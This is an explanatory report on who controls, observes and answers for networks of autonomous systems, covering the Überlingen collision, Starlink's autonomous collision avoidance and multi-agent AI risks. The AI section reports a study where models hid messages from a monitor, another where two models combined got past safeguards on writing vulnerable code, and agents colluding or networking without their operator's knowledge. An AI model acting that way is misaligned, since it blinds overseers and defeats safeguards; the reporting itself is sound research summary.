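# Control, observability and accountability in networks of interacting autonomous systems

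## The questions raised when many autonomous systems act together

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without step-by-step human instruction. A driverless taxi is an autonomous system, unlike a dishwasher, whose sensors only trigger the next step of a fixed cycle. Many autonomous systems now work in networks, where they exchange messages, share sensor data and sometimes pass on what they have learned. An agent is one autonomous system in such a network. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts through software tools, such as a web browser or a code editor.

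Networks of interacting autonomous systems raise four questions. Who is in charge when two machines, or a machine and a person, decide differently? How does the person responsible for the machines know what they perceive and have learned? Who is accountable for the harm if something goes wrong? And what could justify confidence in the whole group, beyond confidence in each member?

The vocabulary for these questions comes from control engineering, safety engineering and law. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the systems and is responsible for supervising them. Allocation of control is the rule or practice that determines whose decision prevails when machines conflict with each other or with people. Observability is how far someone can work out a system's state from the signals its operator receives. For AI agents, the main signal is often a transcript, the stored record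 of an agent's reasoning, messages and actions during one run. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably. It often ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators may add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system during operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system crosses a limit. Assurance is harder for groups of systems because of emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody built or told any single member to produce.

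Nine cases follow: the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, satellites that avoid collisions autonomously, robotaxis in San Francisco that all requested help at once, field trials in which one person supervised a hundred robots, vehicles that share sensor data, the safety case for a robot swarm, behaviors that groups of agents learn without instruction, tracing a failure to an agent and then to a person, and a network that AI agents formed in July 2026 without their operator's knowledge.

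### What engineers expected in 2016

Engineers anticipated much of this. In March 2016 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, the British charity that owns the safety-assurance company Lloyd's Register, gathered engineers, lawyers, ethicists and officials in London for two days and ran an open consultation alongside. The resulting *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) collects expert judgement and contains no experiments of its own. Its warnings about people, pooled knowledge and learning are specific enough to check against later events.

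The Foundation called it a myth, even for skilled operators, that a person will take over when the machine cannot cope, as designers commonly assume. Whether a takeover works depends on how much the person must absorb before the next critical decision, how much time is left, how well trained they are, and how closely they were paying attention beforehand. A driver whose car has driven itself for an hour before entering thick fog is at a disadvantage on most of these. The Foundation cited the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic as examples of information overload leading to bad decisions, and argued that in many such accidents the handover itself forced the errors.

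The paper concluded that the machine should perhaps go on deciding, or make a "graceful pause", even though this will sometimes end in failure. It also predicted that the problem would grow as machines improve, because the situations they still can't handle will be the complicated ones. The advice suits a warehouse robot, which can stop where it stands, much better than it suits an aircraft.

When autonomous systems pool knowledge, false inferences can spread along with useful data. A robot that inspects pipes, for example, can draw on corrosion patterns that other robots recorded elsewhere. The Foundation described the problem as "who checks the data checker" and suggested tools that track where data came from and look for correlations between sources. This remedy is limited because two sources confirm each other only if they could have gone wrong separately. If robot B built its map partly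 from robot A's data, B's agreement with A is very weak evidence that either is right.

The Foundation acknowledged that methods for assuring learning systems had still to be developed. Certification normally compares a system with a specification, but a system that keeps learning in service may learn something that undermines the measurements its certificate is based on. One way to avoid this is to let the system learn first, then switch learning off permanently before testing it, but this gives up part of what made the technology attractive. The Foundation forecast that assurance processes for learning systems would emerge in five to ten years, between 2021 and 2026.

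The Foundation also foresaw problems with accountability. Each component holds data about itself, and after a failure the manufacturers who own that data will hesitate to release anything that bears on their liability. The Foundation thought an independent body might have to collect the evidence, perhaps in exchange for anonymity.

### Four ways to allocate control

A central planner is one program or person that receives reports from every machine and sends each its orders. This makes responsibility fairly easy to locate, but the machines depend on the planner and its communication links. The planning problem also grows very fast as machines are added. For example, ten robots with five possible moves each have nearly ten million joint moves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field by 44 researchers, gives both problems as reasons for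 preferring several agents, because a single agent in charge of everything may face an intractable problem, and when one of several agents fails the others can carry on.

A fixed order of priority settles conflicts in advance. The rule may rank sources of instruction or, like traffic law, specify which of two vehicles gives way. This approach suits situations that leave no time to negotiate, and an operator can read the rule beforehand. The approach fails when two parties follow different rules or meet a situation the rule does not cover.

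Machines can agree on a value without any of them being in charge. They usually do this through a scheme called consensus, in which each machine repeatedly moves its own value towards those of its neighbours. Take three machines with headings of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each of which moves halfway towards the average of the other two. After one round the headings are 22.5, 30 and 37.5, and after two they are roughly 28, 30 and 32. Now suppose that the third machine jams and keeps broadcasting 60. The other two will drift to 60, because theirs are the only values that still move. Engineers also use this effect deliberately. In *Fully Distributed State Estimation for Multi-agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a scheme in which each agent's estimate of its own state acts as the leader that all the others follow. They proved that, under their assumptions, the errors can be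 made to shrink to zero if and only if messages can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through relays.

In the remaining arrangement, the machines run themselves and a person intervenes only when they signal for help or something looks wrong. This needs little human attention. The Foundation reported that in some mines, driverless vehicles carry material along the tunnels while the operator only observes, so one operator can oversee several vehicles. The Foundation's warning about sudden takeovers applies most strongly to this arrangement.

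Real networks mix the four arrangements. A fleet may normally follow a central planner, switch to a fixed rule when two vehicles come close, and call a person when the rule doesn't cover the situation. Someone has to decide which arrangement takes priority when two of them conflict, and designers can easily leave that undecided.

### What an operator can work out from the signals

For simple systems, control theory has an exact test of whether the operator's signals are enough to determine the system's state. The test goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018) gives the standard definition, in which a system is observable if a finite record of its outputs, together with any inputs, uniquely determines its initial state.

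Write the state as a list of n numbers, x. At each time step a fixed matrix A turns the present state into the next one, and the operator receives y, which depends on the state through a second fixed matrix, C, that describes the sensors:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The first reading gives Cx, the next CAx, and the next CA²x. Stacking the matrices C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives a matrix whose rank is the number of independent equations the readings provide about the n unknowns. If the rank is n, the operator can solve for the whole state. If it is lower, some part of the state stays hidden however long the operator watches, because any further rows are combinations of the earlier ones.

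Suppose two robots are parked on a straight track at positions p₁ and p₂, and the operator receives only the gap between them, p₁ − p₂. The operator cannot tell where on the track the pair is, because robots at 3 and 1 metres produce the same 2-metre gap as robots at 103 and 101 metres. In matrix terms, A is the identity matrix I because nothing moves, and the measurement matrix is C = [1 −1]. CA therefore equals C, so the stacked matrix [C; CA] has rank 1, while finding both positions requires rank 2. Driving the robots with known commands does not help, because the commands shift every candidate answer equally. Measuring p₁ as well adds the row [1 0] to C, which raises the rank to 2, and p₂ follows by subtraction.

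*KD-EKF* (2022) applies the same analysis to robots that locate themselves by measuring one another, and shows that without absolute position and heading information the group is not observable, however many robots it has. *Consistent Distributed Cooperative Localization* (2023) works out the case of two robots on a flat surface, where the group's two position coordinates and its overall heading cannot be observed.

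Both papers also describe a fault that an operator would find harder to notice. It occurs in the extended Kalman filter, the standard software for this job, which replaces the true equations of motion with straight-line approximations around its latest estimate. Because that estimate keeps changing, successive approximations are slightly inconsistent with each other. As a result, the filter treats the heading as observable, and its estimated uncertainty about the heading shrinks even though no sensor has measured it.

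Passing the test doesn't guarantee a usable answer either. Suppose the added sensor returns only a hundredth of the robot's true position. The rank is still 2, but a one-centimetre error in the reading becomes a one-metre error in the position. Aguirre and his co-authors describe a coefficient, due to Friedland, that captures the difference. It is the smallest eigenvalue of OᵀO divided by the largest, where O is the stacked matrix. In the example it falls from about 0.15 with the good sensor to about 0.000025 with the bad one. In *Dynamic Sensor Selection for Biomarker Discovery*, Pickard, Stansbury and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a thirteen-variable model of a yeast cell. In theory, monitoring any one gene makes the model observable. Across a thousand simulated states, however, the matrix from any single sensor was in practice short of full rank, and they needed to monitor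 five variables to reach it.

The classical calculation of observability runs into numerical problems on large networks, so researchers often rely only on the wiring diagram. Aguirre and colleagues show that this is not enough, because networks with identical connections can be observable or unobservable depending on which variables pass along them. An operator therefore needs to know more than which machines communicate to determine what can be inferred from the readings.

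Everything so far assumes that A and C are known and fixed, which no longer holds when machines learn. Consider one machine whose state is a single number that follows x(t+1) = a·x(t), where the machine has learned the value of a from experience. The operator reads x perfectly, and the system passes the test for any fixed, known a. But a also affects what the machine will do next, and no sensor reports it. If the readings go from 3 to 6, the operator can infer that a was 2, but if the machine has since updated a, that inference is out of date. While x is 0, every value of a produces the same readings, so the operator cannot use them to detect a learned reaction to a situation that has not yet arisen.

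In principle, *a* can be added to the list of unknowns, but the equations then become nonlinear, the rank depends on the system's current state, and the operator needs an exact model of how the machine learns. In a modern neural network, *a* stands for millions or billions of numbers, and in a network of agents it also depends on what the other agents have sent. Pickard and colleagues judge rank tests impractical for high-dimensional systems with imperfect models, a description that fits learning machines well. They also found that the most informative sensors change as the dynamics change. Reselecting sensors over time improved their estimates of unmeasured genes but still required a model of the changing dynamics.

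Operators of AI agents mostly read transcripts instead of relying on exact tests, but reading can miss hidden messages. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, described by Hammond and colleagues, researchers told one language model to hide a message for another inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5. Because the models were told to hide messages, the results are evidence of their ability to do so but provide little evidence of their inclination. Still, the increase with capability is a poor sign for anyone who relies on reading the messages.

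### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A group of autonomous systems can fail even when each system has passed its own tests. Hammond and colleagues describe three types of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. In collusion, agents cooperate where their designers wanted them to compete, for example as sellers in a market. They also list seven risk factors that make such failures more likely, including private information, errors that spread through a network, and feedback between agents that adapt to one another.

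In one driving test, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for emergency vehicles, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules that called for pulling over to the left. Both then met an ambulance coming from behind on a simulated two-lane road. The pair blocked it in 31 of 40 runs (77.5 percent), compared with 2 of 40 (5 percent) for two copies without the special training. Each specialised model followed a sensible rule, and testing either one only with copies of itself would not have revealed the problem.

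The test was small and used text descriptions of scenes instead of real sensors. The researchers deliberately built the clash into it, so the 77.5 percent figure does not show how often such clashes happen on roads. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where agents must decide in a split second or communicating takes too many resources.

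Failures can also arise without a clash of rules. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote a hundred news articles in different styles, and after each round it answered the same factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6 percent per rewrite, which a test of a single rewrite might well miss. Safeguards can also fail when models are used together. Jones and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, split the task of writing vulnerable computer code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time.

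Many AI agents run on the same few underlying models, so they can make the same mistakes. If two independent checkers each miss one fault in a hundred, both will miss about one fault in ten thousand. If they run on the same model and share its blind spots, both may miss close to one in a hundred, in which case the second checker adds almost nothing.

The most far-reaching possibility in the survey is that a group could acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has, much as termites together build a mound that none could build alone. Hammond and colleagues called this speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. By November 2026 the worry had become more ordinary. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that even if each agent acts as its makers intend, the group may not. They add that no real environment will contain only well-behaved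 agents. If ninety fishing boats turn back to spare a pod of whales but ten keep going and return with full catches, the ninety have less reason to turn back next time.

None of this means that a group is necessarily worse than a single machine. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that a well-built group may tolerate faults better than one agent could, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation hoped in 2016 that machines deciding together might be safer overall. Testing each member separately cannot show whether a given group will be better or worse than a single machine.

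Hammond and colleagues describe two legal obstacles to deciding who should pay when interacting agents cause harm. First, liability often depends on someone's failure to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. Second, even where each agent has a responsible party, a court still has to divide the blame among them. Joint and several liability, a long-established legal rule, helps with the second obstacle by letting the injured person recover the whole sum from any one of those responsible. However, the rule is useful only after somebody has established which person or company is responsible for each agent.

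## Conflicting orders from a controller and a computer: the Überlingen collision of 2002

For more than thirty years, airliners have carried computers that coordinate with each other to avoid collisions. On the night of 1 July 2002, the computers on two aircraft gave their crews correctly coordinated instructions, but the aircraft collided because one crew instead followed an air traffic controller who had ordered the opposite manoeuvre. All 71 people on board died. The wreckage fell around Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance.

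### How the computers choose a manoeuvre

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, needs no equipment on the ground. It relies on transponders, radios that reply automatically to queries from other radios. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft once every five seconds, or once a second when the threat is higher, according to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). It calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the delay before the reply, finds its bearing with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply.

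Dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed gives the time left until they are closest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, the BFU, gives the thresholds at which TCAS alerts pilots. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft would pass too close vertically, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order such as "climb, climb" that also appears on an instrument. At Überlingen the aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second. The warning came when they were 18.4 kilometres, or 50 seconds, apart, and the advisory at 13.2 kilometres, or 36 seconds.

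When both aircraft have TCAS, the computers coordinate by data link. The computer that selects a direction first sends it to the other, which must take the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one changes. At Überlingen the Boeing was about 50 feet below the Tupolev. The logic avoids making flight paths cross, so the Boeing's computer ordered a descent and the Tupolev's ordered a climb.

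TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself, so its calculations rely on the pilot reacting within five seconds and then climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Two aircraft in level flight, 36 seconds from collision, would then each move about 700 feet vertically, leaving about 1,400 feet between them. This calculation no longer holds if only one crew follows its TCAS instruction.

### The last minute

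The Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The Boeing, a DHL cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels, had two pilots on board. Both were flying at 36,000 feet in German airspace, on paths that crossed at right angles. Controllers in Zurich managed that airspace.

One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic while his colleague rested in a lounge, as was customary on quiet nights. Technicians were working on the radar system, which had disabled its visual alert for converging aircraft, and the controller did not know this. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty. The controller had spent much of the previous few minutes trying to telephone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus, which he was handling from a second workstation on a different radio frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an automatic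 alert about the two aircraft 128 seconds before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone him.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic warning; the crew has already seen the Boeing | TCAS traffic warning; the copilot has just left his seat | No signal from either computer |
| 43 | The instructor in command tells the flying pilot to descend | The captain is alone at the controls | Notices the conflict and starts ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
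| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the descent begins | TCAS orders a descent; the captain starts it within about two seconds | Unaware of either TCAS order |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says 'climb'." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | Descending | Awaiting a reply |
| 29 | The crew acknowledges a second order to descend | Descending | Repeats the order, then places the Boeing on the wrong side |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS orders a faster descent; the captain complies | Radar still shows the Boeing close to 36,000 feet |
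| 13 | Descending | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Misses the report while the Airbus is calling |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb; the copilot objects again | Descending | Attending to the Airbus |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | Still attending to the Airbus |

The Tupolev's crew had followed the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than two minutes and could see its lights, but on a dark night they could not judge its height or path by eye. When TCAS ordered them to climb, the Boeing looked about as wide as a 2-millimetre dot seen from a metre away. The controller had just confirmed that he had seen the problem and told them how to solve it, and their display did not show that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend. The BFU thought the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

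Either order alone would have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed safely beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The BFU therefore found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have been enough if TCAS had not intervened.

The computers could reverse their orders, but only under strict conditions, which engineers had added so that frequent reversals would not undermine pilots' trust. One condition was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the direction of the new orders. The two aircraft descended at almost the same height, so the computers did not reverse their orders. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, which Europe has made mandatory, can detect when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending despite opposite orders.

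### Rules that pointed both ways

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS order. It also named systemic causes. The air traffic company's management had tolerated single-person night shifts for years and had failed to keep every open workstation staffed. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

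The guidance on whether to follow the controller or TCAS was contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described correctly following the controller's instructions and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could read as meaning that the controller came first. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's crew had passed a TCAS course but had never practised responding to an advisory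 in a simulator.

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster over Japan on 31 January 2001. A controller mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and ordered a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the captain saw the DC-10 in time to dive beneath it. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people, but all 677 on the two aircraft survived. ICAO's rules were still unclear about which order took priority when the Überlingen collision happened seventeen months later.

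### The computer's order prevails

Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it, and ICAO adopted the principle. *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, a guide from the airlines' association IATA and the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, states the resulting rule. Crews must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must notify the controller immediately. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, repeats the duty in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

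This priority is fixed, and the argument for making it strict is that TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two crews. A pilot who overrides TCAS also defeats the instruction that the other crew is following, usually without knowing what it is. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for making it than TCAS does.

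The priority is still not absolute. A crew may disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and the Tupolev's manual gave ground-proximity warnings priority over TCAS. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. The rule is based on the assumption that obeying is safer on average than letting each crew decide.

### How often pilots obey

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) made the most detailed measurement of pilot compliance in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using twelve months of radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace.

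They judged compliance in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with published thresholds. The lenient method also allows five seconds for the pilot to react and limits how sharply the aircraft can accelerate. The difference matters because even a textbook response to "descend" from level flight takes 5 seconds of reaction and 3.1 seconds of acceleration, slightly more than the eight seconds available. Combining their results for European and other aircraft gives these rates for the main types of order:

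| Order | Number | Followed, strict | Followed, lenient | Opposite, strict | Opposite, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 63% | 42% | under 1% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 55% | 34% | 1% |

Pilots seem rarely to fly against the computer deliberately, as happened at Überlingen. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, highlighted the strict figures and warned that pilots flew 34% of advisories in the opposite direction, but this overstates the problem. Nearly all of those advisories were orders to level off, and in most cases the aircraft was climbing or descending fast when the order came and had not yet stopped.

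Weak and missing responses are common, however. Even under the lenient method, only about a third of pilots fully followed an order to climb or descend, and nearly a quarter showed no response at eight seconds. Airline crews followed 59% of all orders, and business-jet crews followed 40%. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons. They found that aircraft passed farther apart when pilots followed an order to descend, with an average vertical separation of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet when pilots did not respond. These averages come from five and nine cases, so they support the direction of the effect better than its size.

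Fortune (2015) reported that in an earlier EUROCONTROL study, roughly 25% of pilots failed to respond correctly to a first advisory and 36% to a follow-up. The different ways of counting make it impossible to say whether pilots have improved. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* (2025), an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, still lists unfollowed advisories among Europe's top five operational hazards. IATA planned to add the lenient measure to its airline data dashboard in 2025, which would let airlines track their own crews.

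In Switzerland, FOCA found that reports of TCAS advisories had been higher since 2022 than in earlier years, though stable through 2024. Part of the rise may be due to better detection, since more aircraft now fly with transponders that TCAS can detect.

TCAS worked in a recent case near the Canary Islands. On 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing 787 were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet, according to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) on the news site aero.de. After the TCAS alarm, the Airbus descended 500 feet, the Boeing climbed 400 feet, and both continued safely. Spanish investigators have opened an inquiry.

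### Whether controllers should see the order

The rule prevents a repeat of Überlingen only if pilots obey it. Controllers can still give contradictory orders because they usually learn of an advisory from the pilot. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites studies from 2009 in which pilots reported only 48% of advisories to climb or descend. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the radio channel was busy.

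Transponders can send the advisory to the ground automatically. After an incident at Copenhagen, Danish investigators suggested in 2001 that authorities consider giving controllers this information, and the BFU asked ICAO to develop the link in 2004. In EUROCONTROL simulations in 2005 and 2006, displaying the advisory to controllers improved their awareness and made contradictory instructions less likely, and there was no sign that it distracted them.

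Objections to showing TCAS advisories to controllers concern both responsibility and technology. Under ICAO's rules, a controller must keep separating aircraft until the pilot reports the advisory, so the controller's responsibility is unclear when an advisory appears on the screen but the pilot has not reported it. The displayed advisory may also be several seconds old, and TCAS may have reversed it since. Licu (2015), writing from within EUROCONTROL, said in *Why display TCAS resolution advisories at controller working positions* that studies had shown no convincing benefits. A 2014 trial reported in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* found the display feasible but could not determine whether it improved safety. By 2015 several national providers had adopted the display anyway, while the British regulator had told its provider not to.

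The timing at Überlingen suggests that displaying the advisory to the controller would have helped only slightly. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds. Based on the BFU's refresh times, an advisory would have reached the screen about three seconds before the controller repeated his order, which was hardly enough time to read it and hold back the order. A radar that refreshed more often would have given him a better chance.

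### Taking the pilot out of the response

Another way to improve compliance is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. IATA and EUROCONTROL guidance tells crews to disengage the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus developed an alternative, first certified on the A380 in 2009, in which the autopilot carries out the climb or descent while the crew supervises. This removes the delay and the weak responses that dominate the radar data. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot, so the conflict of authority remains. Some satellites, by contrast, now avoid collisions without involving a pilot or a controller. Michalski and Drozdowski grouped their results by aircraft type, not by whether the crew or the autopilot flew the manoeuvre, so their figures cannot show how much the autopilot helps.

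ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, changes how the computer chooses its orders. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that TCAS bases its decisions on a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position. ACAS X uses a range of possible positions and the probability of each. Before any flight, engineers assign a very large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to unnecessary alerts and reversals. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to calculate the penalty for each order in each situation, and stores the results in a table.

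Suppose there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft is below and a 40% chance that it is above. If a climb costs 1 when the other aircraft is below and 5 when it is above, its expected cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. If a descent costs 5 and 1 in the same two cases, its expected cost is 3.4, so ACAS X orders the climb. ACAS X can also use more sources of data than TCAS, including sensors that detect aircraft without transponders. However, engineers cannot check its huge table of costs by reading it, as they could a short set of rules, so they depend heavily on simulated encounters to assure its safety. ACAS X also still relies on pilots to obey its orders, unless an autopilot flies them.

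### Who answered for the collision

German law barred the BFU from assigning blame, so it was left to the courts to hold people accountable. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The controller never stood trial. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in February 2004.

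In September 2007 a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth person convicted was fined. The court thus placed criminal responsibility mainly on people who had organised the night's work and had not been at the radar screen.

Liability was a separate question because Skyguide, a Swiss company, had been controlling aircraft over Germany. In July 2006 a court in Konstanz ruled that Germany was liable to Bashkirian Airlines for Skyguide's mistakes. The court held that air traffic control was a task of the state and that Germany had never validly transferred it to Skyguide. Germany appealed, then settled with the airline in 2013 before a higher court had ruled on the issue.

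## Satellites that avoid collisions by themselves: Starlink and other operators

Satellites have no equivalent of an air traffic controller. The United States sends out collision warnings, but no authority can order every satellite to move or stay put. About 16,000 working spacecraft were in orbit by June 2026, and more than 10,000 belonged to Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX. The rest belonged to other companies, universities, armed forces and space agencies in many countries.

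In September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) raised the orbit of Aeolus, an Earth science satellite, to avoid a Starlink satellite. Afterwards Holger Krag of ESA said that without traffic rules, collision avoidance "has to rely on the pragmatism of the involved operators", according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. There are still no binding traffic rules, but SpaceX now has software on its satellites decide whether to move them.

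### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

The software needs predictions of where each object will be over the next few days. Ground radars track most objects a few times a day. Operators know their own satellites' positions more accurately, from onboard navigation receivers. They can publish an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions and velocities that includes planned manoeuvres. A good ephemeris comes with a covariance, which describes how far off each prediction may be. A screening service compares the predicted paths and sends a warning, called a conjunction data message, when two come close. A US Space Force squadron does this through the website Space-Track.org, in eight-hour cycles.

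The software then estimates the probability of a collision. In the simplest case, where the position is equally uncertain in every direction and the satellites are small compared with that uncertainty, the formula is:

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted miss distance, R is the combined radius of the two satellites, and σ is the combined uncertainty in their positions. If two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres are predicted to pass 300 metres apart, with an uncertainty of 100 metres, the probability of collision is about 1 in 18,000. If one operator is overconfident and the published data put the uncertainty at 50 metres, the calculated probability falls to about 1 in 3 billion, and neither satellite moves.

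Operators customarily move a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. The Space Safety Coalition's *Best Practices for the Sustainability of Space Operations* (2024), a voluntary code, uses the same threshold. SpaceX (2026) reported a threshold of 3 in 10 million, more than 300 times lower, in its half-yearly filing with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A Starlink satellite would therefore move in the 1-in-18,000 encounter, even though that risk is below the customary threshold.

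Operators also respond differently when the threshold is crossed. At ESA, several teams typically start working on a possible manoeuvre (Oktenli, 2026, *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*). At Starlink, the software plans the manoeuvre and the satellite carries it out. SpaceX publishes updated Starlink orbits every hour, so the next round of screening can use the new path. SpaceX's *Space Safety Best Practices* advises other operators to publish their manoeuvres before making them.

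### What the manoeuvre counts mean

SpaceX's filings give these totals for avoidance manoeuvres:

| Six months ending | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two figures come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the third from a report by Alta Grove. The number of maneuvers nearly tripled between the first two periods, but SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for making them. De Selding warned in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that this made it hard to judge how crowded the orbits had become.

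The latest rise, of 39%, came after that change, so the lower threshold does not explain it unless SpaceX lowered the threshold again. The fleet grew from more than 9,000 satellites to more than 10,000 in roughly the same period. If manoeuvres rose in proportion to the fleet, fleet growth would account for about a quarter of the increase. Other fleets also grew, and SpaceX began moving about 4,400 satellites to a lower orbit. SpaceX also uses criteria based on miss distance, but did not report how many manoeuvres they triggered.

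Most of these encounters would have ended harmlessly without a manoeuvre. If each of the 207,152 had a collision probability of exactly 3 in 10 million and SpaceX had ignored them all, the expected number of collisions would have been 207,152 × 0.0000003, or about 0.06 in six months, which is about one every eight years. This is a rough minimum, because most of the encounters should have been above that threshold, although the miss-distance criteria may have added some below it. If the average probability was 1 in 100,000, the manoeuvres prevented about two collisions in six months. SpaceX did not publish the individual probabilities, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

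Some collision risk also remains after each manoeuvre. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, put it at about one in a million per manoeuvre in an interview for *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). He expects the Starlink fleet to pass a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. On his figure, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres is 63%. However, one in a million is higher than the threshold at which Starlink satellites move. If each manoeuvre reduces the risk to 3 in 10 million, the chance falls to 26%. Lewis's point still holds, because any fixed risk per manoeuvre adds up as the number of manoeuvres grows.

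Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, doubts the collision probabilities. Air drag changes with space weather in ways nobody can yet predict, so he thinks satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and wasting fuel. If he is right, both calculations above are less reliable than they look.

### Who moves and who stays put

Suppose two satellites are about to collide and each can shift its path up or down by one kilometre. If both choose at random, half the time they move in opposite directions and pass two kilometres apart, and half the time they move in the same direction and still collide. If one satellite has the right of way and stays on its path, the other can move either way and they always pass one kilometre apart. The average separation is the same under both schemes, but only the second reliably prevents the collision.

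TCAS handles this problem with a data link between the two aircraft, but satellites with different owners generally have no such link. The Aerospace Corporation (2023) compared them to ships approaching each other in fog with broken radios, and suggested adapting some maritime rules about which vessel gives way.

Sharing intentions can partly replace a rule. If both operators publish their new orbits and choose again at random every hour, the chance that their choices have matched every time halves with each attempt, to 1 in 32 after five. Sharing works better if one operator publishes first and the other reads the plan before acting. On SpaceX's screening platform, an operator can submit a "hypothetical" trajectory and see the results privately. Once it commits to a path, it submits a "definitive" trajectory that all users can see.

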